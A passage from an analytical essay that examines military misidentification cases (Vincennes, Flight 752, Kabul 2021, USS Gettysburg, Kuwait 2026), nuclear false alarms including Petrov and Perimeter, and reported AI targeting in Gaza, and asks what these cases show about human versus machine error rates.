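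At about 15 miles the aircraft was at 11,000 feet and climbing. The tactical information coordinator, who called out details of the track to the rest of the team, then began reporting, and eventually yelling, that it was descending. Rogers's air-defence adviser passed this on without checking the readout in front of him, which would have shown the altitude rising. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. The Airbus was then about ten miles away, at nearly 13,000 feet and still climbing.

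Two specialists from the Navy's medical corps suggested that the coordinator had experienced "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once he was certain of an F-14 attack, his mind rejected information that did not fit. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the coordinator may have called out the distance, which was falling, and his listeners mistook it for the altitude. Neither explanation can be proved, and three other sailors also believed that the aircraft was descending, though perhaps not independently. Their memories are poor evidence, since several of the crew recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet before or at the launch, but the tapes show the Airbus at that height only 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

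The crew had some reason to expect a fighter. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the area issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. But crews challenged aircraft that already looked suspicious, so the challenges are a poor guide to the overall mix of air traffic. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the Oman air traffic centre in one week that July. Even an F-14 might have been on patrol rather than attacking, since the Iranian air force's last confirmed attack on a ship had been five months earlier.

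Aegis had the airliner's correct course, speed, altitude and IFF code, and Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on these data alone. But Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed that this was still "a matter for human judgment". The Mode 3 code fitted an airliner but could not prove that it was one, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode 3. The only aircraft type on the screen was F-14, which a sailor had entered. The investigation therefore does not support accounts that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew overruled it. Nor was this a case of the algorithm aversion that psychologists measure in the laboratory, because Aegis had given no advice for the crew to reject.

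The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought that the last of them "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely that one piece of information had been decisive, because the aircraft was coming closer, had not answered warnings and would have counted as a possible enemy even without the F-14 label. Crist's view fits the sequence better, since Rogers held fire at 20 miles and gave the order only after he heard that the aircraft was descending. But Rogers was also running out of time to intercept an attacker, and the tapes cannot show how much each factor influenced him.

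The captain of the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft harmless because it would not pass close to his ship, it was sending no radar signals, and he knew that F-14s were poorly suited to attacking ships. Two of his crew remembered evaluating it as a flight for Muslim pilgrims, and one said they had told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not recall hearing it. The captain's task was easier than Rogers's because the Sides was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not flying straight at it. Still, the information needed to doubt an attack was available to people as well as to the computer.

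Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines*, based on leaks, reported that overwrought sailors had misread the radar data. That fairly summarises the altitude error but not the whole case. The IFF unit made it easy to attribute one aircraft's reply to another, and the large screen could not show altitude in real time. Fogarty recommended changes to both. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the defence secretary promised to modify the displays and test operators psychologically, and that nobody faced discipline. Crist had sent the air-defence adviser a letter of censure, but the secretary had it withdrawn.

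The first official account was badly wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared Crowe's original statement with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had said the aircraft was outside its air corridor, at 7,000 to 9,000 feet and diving. Without the tapes, the crew's mistaken belief might have remained the official account.

### Flight 752, 2020: wrong data and a person who fired

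On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people aboard. According to a report by Iran's civil aviation organisation, summarised in The Ukrainian Week's *Iran report on downed Ukrainian jet blames misaligned air defence system* (2020), the crew had moved the battery that morning and failed to recalibrate it, so it displayed false information. Iranian forces were on high alert for American retaliation after firing missiles at US troops in Iraq.

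The German broadcaster DW reported that the resulting radar error was 107 degrees. A radar misaligned in this way shows every aircraft in the wrong direction. Binnie (2020), writing for the defence publisher Janes, identified the weapon as a Tor-M1, a tracked short-range missile system, and noted that the Iranian report gave the airliner's false bearing as 52 degrees in its text but 56 on its map. In either case, the airliner, which had just left Tehran's main airport, appeared to be north-east of the battery. The error should not have changed the airliner's apparent height or speed, so the missile crew still had some correct information.

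A wrong bearing also does not explain why anyone fired. The Ukrainian Week says that the operators did not seek authorisation, while other press accounts of the same report say that they tried to reach their command and got no reply. The difference affects who is to blame, but in both versions a person launched without approval. The formal requirement for approval was a human check that could have prevented the deaths. Other airliners had left the same airport unharmed that morning.

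Iran's evidence is much weaker than Fogarty's. Iran investigated its own forces, after first attributing the crash to a technical problem. In his foreword to the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau wrote that Canadian intelligence had established the cause before Iran conceded it. Iran's final report again blamed the misaligned radar and an operator's error, according to Reuters' *Iran's final report blames air defence operator error for Ukraine plane crash* (2021). Canada replied that the report appeared incomplete and did not try to answer the critical questions. The radar error is plausible and specific, but outsiders cannot check it against recorded data as they can with the Vincennes.

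### Kabul, 2021: an error with hours to think

The decisions in both airliner cases took minutes or less, but people can also make such errors when they have hours, as the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and US forces expected another attack. They had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla, and analysts followed one for about eight hours, decided that its driver was preparing a bombing and had a drone fire a missile at it. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

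No public evidence suggests that software chose the car. People watched a driver collect colleagues and load containers, and they interpreted each ordinary act as part of a plot. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law. He attributed the mistake to errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication. Video showed a child near the target two minutes before the launch, although Said thought this was easy to miss in real time. He recommended assigning someone in the room to challenge the prevailing view. As with the Vincennes, the first official account was false, and the Pentagon defended the strike for more than two weeks before admitting the mistake.

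The analysts watched for eight hours, which gave them more chances to notice their mistake but also more material to interpret as support for their theory. A person who approves an attack can therefore have time and information and still fail to catch an error.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024: a broken identification system

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two crew members of one jet ejected just before a missile hit it, and both survived. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire.

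The carrier group had just attacked Houthi forces in Yemen, and the Houthis answered with drones and missiles sooner than the Navy expected. The Gettysburg's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. They labelled the two returning jets "unknown", and then took one for an anti-ship cruise missile. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the equipment faults that contributed to the error. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system failed intermittently, sometimes displaying old replies or failing to match replies with radar tracks. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also dropped out repeatedly. The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was down, so they could mistake a missing reply for a sign of danger.

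Other sources of information were also poor. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the airborne radar plane overhead also had problems. After someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", the battle watch captain, an officer with the strike group, did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. An immediate order might still have come too late, since the Gettysburg fired both missiles within about two minutes.

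The Navy's investigators blamed the captain of the Gettysburg most directly. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that they judged his decision neither reasonable nor prudent given the information he had. He had lost awareness of the situation, and his team could not help him regain it. The investigators also faulted preparation, since the ship had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the strike group whose air defence it was coordinating.

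This looks more like a human error in the Navy's published summary than in its full investigation. The summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites a lack of joint training, of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and of cohesion in the group, but does not mention the IFF or Link 16. The full investigation mentions both, and a Navy officer told The War Zone that the IFF fault had affected other ships too. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

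Discipline is no better as a measure of error. The Gettysburg's captain lost his command about a month after a shootdown that killed nobody, while Rogers kept his after one that killed 290 people. Both had relied on their teams. The Gettysburg's investigators held that its captain could have understood the faults in his equipment and crew beforehand and reduced the danger. Fogarty thought Rogers had acted prudently on what his team told him. Two panels can apply different standards to similar conduct, so the number of reprimands would depend on the panels' standards as well as the captains' conduct.

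### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, local time, during the war with Iran. US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, which were facing Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. The statement did not identify the weapon and said the cause was under investigation.

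Many readers took "air defences" to mean missiles fired from the ground. The Wall Street Journal then reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three F-15Es. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) called this a completely different picture. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* could not independently confirm the report but said the damage to one aircraft appeared to fit it. According to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, Air & Space Forces Magazine's sources also pointed to at least one Kuwaiti fighter, which may have been responding to Iranian drones.

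A pilot is more likely to have fired than a ground battery, because the damage and the separate press reports both point to a pilot. But the reports may share sources, and all of them rest on early information. No official finding appears to have followed. If a ground battery fired, the case might belong with the Patriot shootdowns, depending on the weapon and its mode.

Later video suggested that the pilot had been close enough to see the F-15Es. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* calls such an engagement bizarre and says how it happened is still far from clear. Fogarty had written in 1988 that seeing an aircraft was the only positive means of distinguishing friendly or civilian aircraft from hostile ones. But pilots can misidentify aircraft they see. In April 1994 two American F-15 pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters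 over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing 26 people.

### Why these cases give no human error rate

People made serious errors in all the investigated cases, with and without time pressure, and with good and bad data. Errors also spread, as the officers around Rogers repeated one another's reports and the analysts in Kabul shared one theory about the car. Their agreement was not an independent check, and neither was the agreement among the Patriot batteries near Karbala.

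These inquiries do not show that machines would have done better. Fogarty's remark that the Aegis data might have stopped Rogers from firing concerns a captain reading correct numbers, not a computer deciding alone. An automatic mode might have treated an approaching aircraft without a friendly IFF reply as a target. The false bearing for Flight 752 and the Gettysburg's missing IFF replies could have misled a fully automatic weapon as easily as they misled people.

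These inquiries, like those on Patriot, do not contain the counts needed to compare error rates. Even the 150 challenges in the Gulf cannot serve as a denominator, because they exclude the many aircraft that crews identified without a challenge, and because Fogarty counted them as a result of a disaster.

The conditions differed as well. Patriot crews were defending against ballistic missiles, Rogers faced an aircraft during a gunfight, and the analysts in Kabul were judging a driver's intentions. A higher error rate in any one group might reflect a harder task. The cases also don't divide cleanly into human and machine errors, because a crew misaligned the Tor's radar and the design of an IFF unit helped mislead the Vincennes's crew.

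A fair test would give crews and computers the same tracks and compare their labels with what the aircraft turned out to be. Navies may already have much of the data for this. The Vincennes's tapes preserved the system's data and most of the operators' actions during the 1988 shootdown, and similar recordings from uneventful days would include the correct identifications that inquiries leave out.

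## The record of false alarms in nuclear warning systems

Nuclear warning centres recorded some of the figures missing from the naval inquiries, including figures for uneventful days. In 1979 American officers held 1,544 routine conferences about harmless detections or changes to their sensors, and 78 more about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. None of the detections in either period was an attack. These figures come from *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), a report by Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater.

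### From sensor to president

The American system used infrared satellites to detect a missile's hot exhaust shortly after launch and ground radars to detect the missile itself some minutes later. Because the two kinds of sensor measured different physical effects, a natural event that caused a false alarm in one was unlikely to cause one in the other. A land-based Soviet missile would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and one launched from a submarine would have taken less time.

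Four command posts watched for an attack. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command, was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, was in Nebraska. The third post was in the Pentagon, and the fourth, its backup, was in Maryland. The satellites and the newest submarine-warning radars sent data straight to all four. Other sensors reported only to NORAD, whose computers analysed the data and passed on the results.

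People checked the system's warnings in up to three kinds of conference. Duty officers first discussed unclear data in a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers, and some forces began preparing to survive an attack. The third kind, a missile attack conference, would have added the president, who alone could order a nuclear strike. Officers held four threat assessment conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, but as of October 1980 nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

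The satellites had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch, so they also reacted to other sources of heat. No attack ever came, so every alarm was false, however good the equipment. The counts therefore show how well officers dismissed false alarms, but not how well they would have recognised a real attack, because a crew that disbelieved every alarm would have had the same perfect record.

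The number of false alarms also depends on what counts as one. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (1978), Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, told President Jimmy Carter there had been only seven since 1960. NORAD's commander had expressed no confidence in any of those warnings.

Sensors themselves sometimes caused false alarms. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, reported in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that on 3 October 1979 one of three West Coast radars indicated, with high confidence, that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. The Pentagon telephoned Odom at four in the morning, and he wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

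### November 1979: test data on live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, including over 200 missiles from submarines. The data came from a simulated attack and had somehow entered the live system, but NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post left without him. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the alarm to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

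Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed contradictions within 60 seconds because they also received data directly from sensors. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine missiles. Brown wrote that officers rejected the alarm in under six minutes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD made its own assessment after eight minutes. Either way, people had time to compare sources, which was mainly how they recognized the alarm as false. If the simulation had also entered the direct sensor feeds, the sources might have agreed.

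NORAD's commander reported that months of tests in the official investigation had failed to reproduce the fault behind the false alarm, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it (Hartinger 1980). Many accounts, including the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, instead blame a technician who loaded the wrong tape. The Air Force later built a separate test centre for $16 million, so that engineers no longer had to test software on the live system.

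The Union of Concerned Scientists also repeats the popular claim that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown told Carter in a memo that no nuclear forces had increased their alert. He had reason to sound reassuring, but the memo was top secret and he admitted other mistakes in it, so his version is more credible.

The best-known story about this alarm is also doubtful. Robert Gates, a former White House official, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning and reported 250 missiles, then 2,200. In his account, Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom called again to say other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes this story, which Gates heard from Brzezinski. The hour and the numbers fit the alarm of June 1980 better, so the story may combine two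 events.

### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them messages. These had the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In June 1980 a faulty chip in a communications unit began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

At 2.26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine missiles, and seconds later 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Within two minutes of the first false display, bomber crews were heading to their aircraft to start the engines. Brown's memo to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), reports that SAC's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles after six minutes, and that the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles after twelve minutes and, soon afterwards, 220 that had supposedly already landed. NORAD's own screen, which received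 its data by another route, showed nothing false.

Air Force staff told the Senate investigators that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. They gave three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible sequence, and the numbers differed between posts. The last two reasons required some judgement about what an attack would look like.

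Some of the people involved acted before anyone had made that judgement. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack, and did so. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident by telling everyone that there was no threat. But such a conference also triggered protective measures, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off even though NORAD had already confirmed that nothing was happening. In both cases a person followed a fixed rule much as a computer would have. SAC later told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data before alerting the bombers.

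Engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June it sent false warnings again. A software correction failed to stop the warnings, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. Brown had drawn "considerable reassurance" from the November 1979 alarm. He now told Carter that the situation was very serious and that he did not want repeated false alarms to make people ignore a real one.

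NORAD temporarily switched to a backup computer that gave all the command posts the same information. This made confusion less likely but removed one of the clues that had exposed the fault. GAO later criticised the command posts for processing data differently, because they might reach different assessments of a real attack. Hart and Goldwater worried that officers busy tracing stray data might not have been able to handle an attack that followed.

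Official bodies disagreed about the danger. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had been in no way close to nuclear war. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) concluded that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis, and in 1985 GAO testified that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These judgements concern different risks. Starting a bomber's engines is many steps from a nuclear attack, but Soviet officers who saw American forces preparing might have responded. An American defence official could not rule out such a chain reaction when journalists asked about it.

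### September 1983: Petrov and the Soviet chain of command

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the shift at the control centre south of Moscow. He told his superiors by telephone that it was a false alarm. The satellite had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile exhaust.

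Petrov said in interviews after the Cold War that he thought the United States would not start a war with only five missiles, and that he distrusted the new system. Staff who watched the satellite's images could not see a launch, and ground radars detected nothing. The radar evidence was weak at first, because the radars could not detect a missile until it rose above their horizon. Petrov said he decided within minutes and was far from certain.

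Petrov controlled no weapons and could not order a launch, although popular accounts say he alone prevented a nuclear war. His centre reported to the headquarters of the warning forces and the General Staff, and only the country's leaders could authorise a strike. If he had confirmed the attack, officers above him could still have waited to see whether the radars detected missiles. Russia's mission to the United Nations made this argument in 2006, though Russia has an obvious interest in making it. The mission said that neither country would ever consider a nuclear strike on data from a single system.

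There are also reasons to think his superiors might have believed a confirmed warning. The KGB's main objective since 1981 had been not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech by Yuri Andropov, then its chairman, published by the National Security Archive (2018). By 1983 Andropov led the country and was gravely ill. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* cites a US advisory board, which found that Soviet authority to use nuclear weapons in these years was "held captive" to the succession of leaders. The board also described a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike from military, political and economic indicators. Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, thought the whole Soviet system was prepared to expect an attack and retaliate quickly.

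Petrov therefore probably reduced the risk by discrediting the alarm early, but the size of that risk is unknown. The evidence comes mainly from the memories of Petrov and other former officers, and outsiders have no Soviet equivalent of the Senate report or Brown's memos. The available evidence doesn't show how long the General Staff would have waited for a second source, or what Andropov would have done without one.

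### January 1995: a real rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. A Russian warning radar detected it. Unlike the earlier alarms, this one came from a real rocket, but it was misidentified because its track resembled that of a missile from an American submarine in the Norwegian Sea. Russian planners feared that a single missile might be used to blind their radars before a larger attack.

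Norway had notified Russia of the rocket launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. The warning went up the chain of command, and President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", a portable terminal for communicating with his commanders, for the first time. Analysts usually put the time for a decision at about ten minutes. Within that time, officers saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it came down near Svalbard about 24 minutes after launch.

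Analysts disagree about how close the 1995 alarm came to disaster. Some in the West regard it as the most dangerous false alarm since the Cold War, because it reached a president. Others doubt that Yeltsin faced a real decision, and Russian commentators suspected that he was exaggerating the episode to distract from the war in Chechnya. Relations with Washington were fairly good, which made a surprise attack implausible. Petrov had dismissed five missiles as too few for an attack, but a single rocket alarmed the officers in 1995, which shows that his rule of thumb was fallible.

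### Perimeter: retaliation after the leaders are dead

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", because its leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could retaliate. Former Soviet officers say the system went on duty in 1985. Most detailed accounts describe it as semi-automatic, although the nickname suggests that it would launch missiles by itself.

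In these accounts, the General Staff first had to activate Perimeter in a crisis. Sensors then monitored Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions, and the system checked whether it still had contact with the leadership. If there had been explosions and contact was lost, authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As the rockets flew across the country, they would broadcast launch orders to missiles in silos, and those missiles would fire without further action by their crews.

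In the Soviet Perimeter system, machines detected the attack, checked the conditions and distributed the order, while people switched the system on and approved the launch. The officers in the bunker would have had very little information beyond the sensor data, and nobody to consult. The National Security Archive reports that Blair was uneasy about leaving launch orders to so few people and so much automation. Designers reportedly considered a fully automatic version, but Soviet leaders rejected it. These details come largely from interviews, because Russia has not released the records. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed, but did not describe its current design.

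Automation may have reduced the risk of a launch on a false alarm, because a leader who is confident of retaliation even after his own death has less reason to fire on an unconfirmed warning. American officials also wanted to be able to wait. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, written just after the June 1980 alarms, Odom recommended command systems that could survive an attack, so that a president would not have to respond within the "five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". But if Perimeter's sensors had failed in a crisis, the officers in the bunker would have been the last check.

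### Learning from near misses

People rejected all four alarms. Many writers conclude from this that people must keep control of nuclear weapons, and several nuclear powers have since promised to ensure this. Brown made a similar argument in 1980, when he told Carter that "human safeguards" would catch every false alert and that there was "no chance" one would lead anyone to take an irreversible step.

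Four successes do not justify that much confidence. If a check fails with probability q each time, and the cases are independent, the chance that it works all four times is (1 − q)⁴. A check that failed one time in three would still work all four times about 20 per cent of the time. The cases are also a biased sample. If a check had failed and led to a nuclear war, there might be no archives and nobody to study them. Anyone able to study the record would therefore find an unbroken series of successes, whether the checks were excellent or poor.

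Survivorship bias is weaker for smaller failures, because people survive them and can record them. We can measure how far each alarm got before someone stopped it. In November 1979 fighters and an airborne command post took off, and in June 1980 bomber crews started their engines. Yet none of the American alarms led to a missile attack conference, which is modest evidence that the later checks had some safety margin.

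Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that officials learned too little from such events because they blamed a cheap chip or one person's mistake. He also points out that a false alarm might have coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. This was a realistic possibility, since the faulty chip produced false missile warnings less than three months after NORAD called a threat assessment conference about real Soviet training launches. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that NORAD called that conference in March 1980 because one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

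The role of human judgement in catching these false alarms is also hard to separate from that of the sensors. A simple automatic rule that ignored any alarm unless both satellites and radars detected missiles would have rejected the American alarms of November 1979 and June 1980. It would probably also have rejected the Soviet alarm of 1983, provided it could wait for the radars. Such a rule could fail in a real attack that destroyed or blinded one kind of sensor, and engineers would still have to decide how long it should wait. But because it would probably have worked in all three cases, they are poor evidence for human judgement as such and better evidence for independent sensors and enough time to compare them.

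Petrov's decision is the best evidence for human judgement, because he considered an enemy's likely intentions before radar could confirm or rule out an attack. In June 1980 officers similarly recognised that the reported missile numbers did not fit a real attack. A programmer could have written either test into a computer, but only after someone had thought of it.

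## Press and UN reports on target lists in Gaza and on drones that select targets

According to accounts that some Israeli intelligence officers gave journalists, officers in the Gaza war largely stopped looking for errors in a program they believed was right nine times in ten. The alarms that officers checked in the nuclear command posts, by contrast, always proved false. Outsiders cannot examine logs of the checks in Gaza as they can the Vincennes's tapes, so they must rely on interviews with mostly unnamed officers, a few talks by commanders and the army's replies.

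The war began on 7 October 2023, when militants led by Hamas killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. By mid-December Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The army said AI had helped it select many of them.

### From data to strike

Two programs reportedly did most of the target listing in Gaza. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, marks buildings and other structures, while Lavender rates people. The Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call published the first detailed accounts. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) covered the Gospel and drew on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services. Its *‘Lavender’* (2024) drew on interviews with six intelligence officers who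 had served in the war and had used AI to find targets. The Washington Post's *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024) later investigated both programs, using documents and interviews with more than a dozen people.

The Gospel draws on intercepted communications, satellite images, social media and sensors on drones and aircraft. According to The Washington Post, it combines hundreds of algorithms that each make a narrow prediction. One searches satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging when it buried rockets. An analyst vets each recommendation before a senior officer adds it to the "target bank", a list of coordinates. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff who had championed these tools, said that analysts used to find 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the machine produced 100 a day. His figures measure the number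 of proposed targets, not their accuracy.

Engineers built Lavender by training a model on data about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program compares most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents with these members and gives almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. Belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant raises the score, as does frequently changing phones or addresses. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.

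The war could make these signs less reliable. One of +972's sources said that people in a war constantly change phones, lose them or give them to relatives. The program also marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a name and nickname with a militant. Some of these errors probably came from the training data. A source who worked with the data science team said the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers among the examples.

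According to this account, officers used Lavender only as an aid for about two weeks. Intelligence staff then checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. In response, the army approved Lavender for general use, and officers no longer had to examine the intelligence behind each selection. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target. He said he checked only that the target was a man, often by listening to a voice, because the armed wings have no women, but this check could not detect civilian men.

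Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", reported when a marked man had entered his family's home. Before a strike, officers also had to estimate how many civilians it would kill. Just Security describes a rudimentary statistical model for this, which divided Gaza into 620 sectors of several city blocks each. A soldier told the Post how his unit had used such a program for about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. It calculated

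estimated occupancy = people located through their phones / people thought to live in the district

and displayed a green light if the result was 25 per cent or less. A commander could then decide whether to bomb. Suppose that 1,000 people normally live in a district and the program detects 240 phones. It would show 24 per cent and a green light. But if half of those who stayed were children without phones, 480 people would still be there, and a district-wide average cannot show whether they were all sheltering in the building that the army meant to bomb.

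Across the five steps from detection to attack, the software did most of the detecting, identifying and ranking, while people set the threshold, approved the strikes and carried them out. +972 treats the Gospel and Lavender as separate programs, but the Post reports that Lavender's estimates fed into the Gospel. If the Post is right, an error about a person could also put a building on the target list.

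### What 10 per cent of 37,000 means

Four of +972's sources said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. Combined with the sample check, this gives an obvious calculation:

0.10 × 37,000 = 3,700 people wrongly marked

The 10 per cent is the share of errors among the people the program marked, not the share of Gaza's civilians it marked by mistake. Descriptions such as "90% accurate" (Fortune, 2024) could mean either. A program that wrongly marked 10 per cent of all 2.3 million residents would have made some 230,000 errors. Wrongly marking only about one civilian in 600 would be enough to produce 3,700 errors, which is another example of the base-rate problem.

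The figure of 3,700 is uncertain even as an estimate of how many people were wrongly marked. If the sample contained 300 people, the true error rate could, by chance alone, be anywhere from about 7 to 14 per cent, or 2,600 to 5,200 people. The sample and the list of 37,000 may also reflect different thresholds, which is a more serious problem. B. said that 37,000 was the peak and that the number "changed all the time" with the definition of a Hamas operative. He also said that officers attacked people with lower scores on days without enough targets.

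Lowering a threshold normally adds weaker cases. In an invented example, a strict threshold marks 20,000 people, 10 per cent of them wrongly, and a looser one adds 17,000, 30 per cent of them wrongly. The longer list then contains 7,100 errors, or 19 per cent, although the sample check had found 10 per cent.

The staff's standard for a correct result is also doubtful, because they checked for affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed police officers and officials as well as fighters. If they counted police officers as correct results, the share of non-fighters would have been higher than 10 per cent. But some people they counted as errors may have belonged to another armed group. The sample also does not cover militants whom the program missed.

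These figures do not show how many people were wrongfully killed. Some wrongly marked people presumably survived because officers rejected them as targets, could not find them or never reached them. B. gave no exact count of those killed, saying only that the army had "[taken] out thousands of people". A strike on one wrongly marked person could also kill a whole family. Two sources said that the army permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The 10 per cent would not include civilians killed alongside a militant whom Lavender had identified correctly. The number of civilians killed in strikes on Lavender's targets could therefore be far above 3,700, while the number killed because of a misidentification could be above or below that figure.

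### The army's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the central claims in a reply to the Guardian. The army said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the supposed system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants whom the army could attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. It also said it assesses expected civilian harm for each strike individually, which contradicts the claim of a fixed allowance of 15 or 20 civilians, and it denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

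Part of this denial is hard to reconcile with what an Israeli officer had already said in public. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. He said that the army had used it in 2021 and that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold. Such a system predicts whether someone is a militant, even if the army describes the software differently. Like the army, he stressed that people made the final decisions.

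The statement about directives is more plausible, but it does not answer the officers' main allegation, because an army can require independent examinations while some of its units skip them. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which tries to reconcile the two sides, notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. It attributes the pace to staff who work day and night. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the army opens its systems to outsiders. It still concludes that the army has used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

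### Was the check really 20 seconds?

The well-known claim about 20 seconds rests on one officer's account of how he handled junior targets early in the war. An assessment of civilian harm still had to follow, so he did not claim that the whole decision to bomb took 20 seconds.

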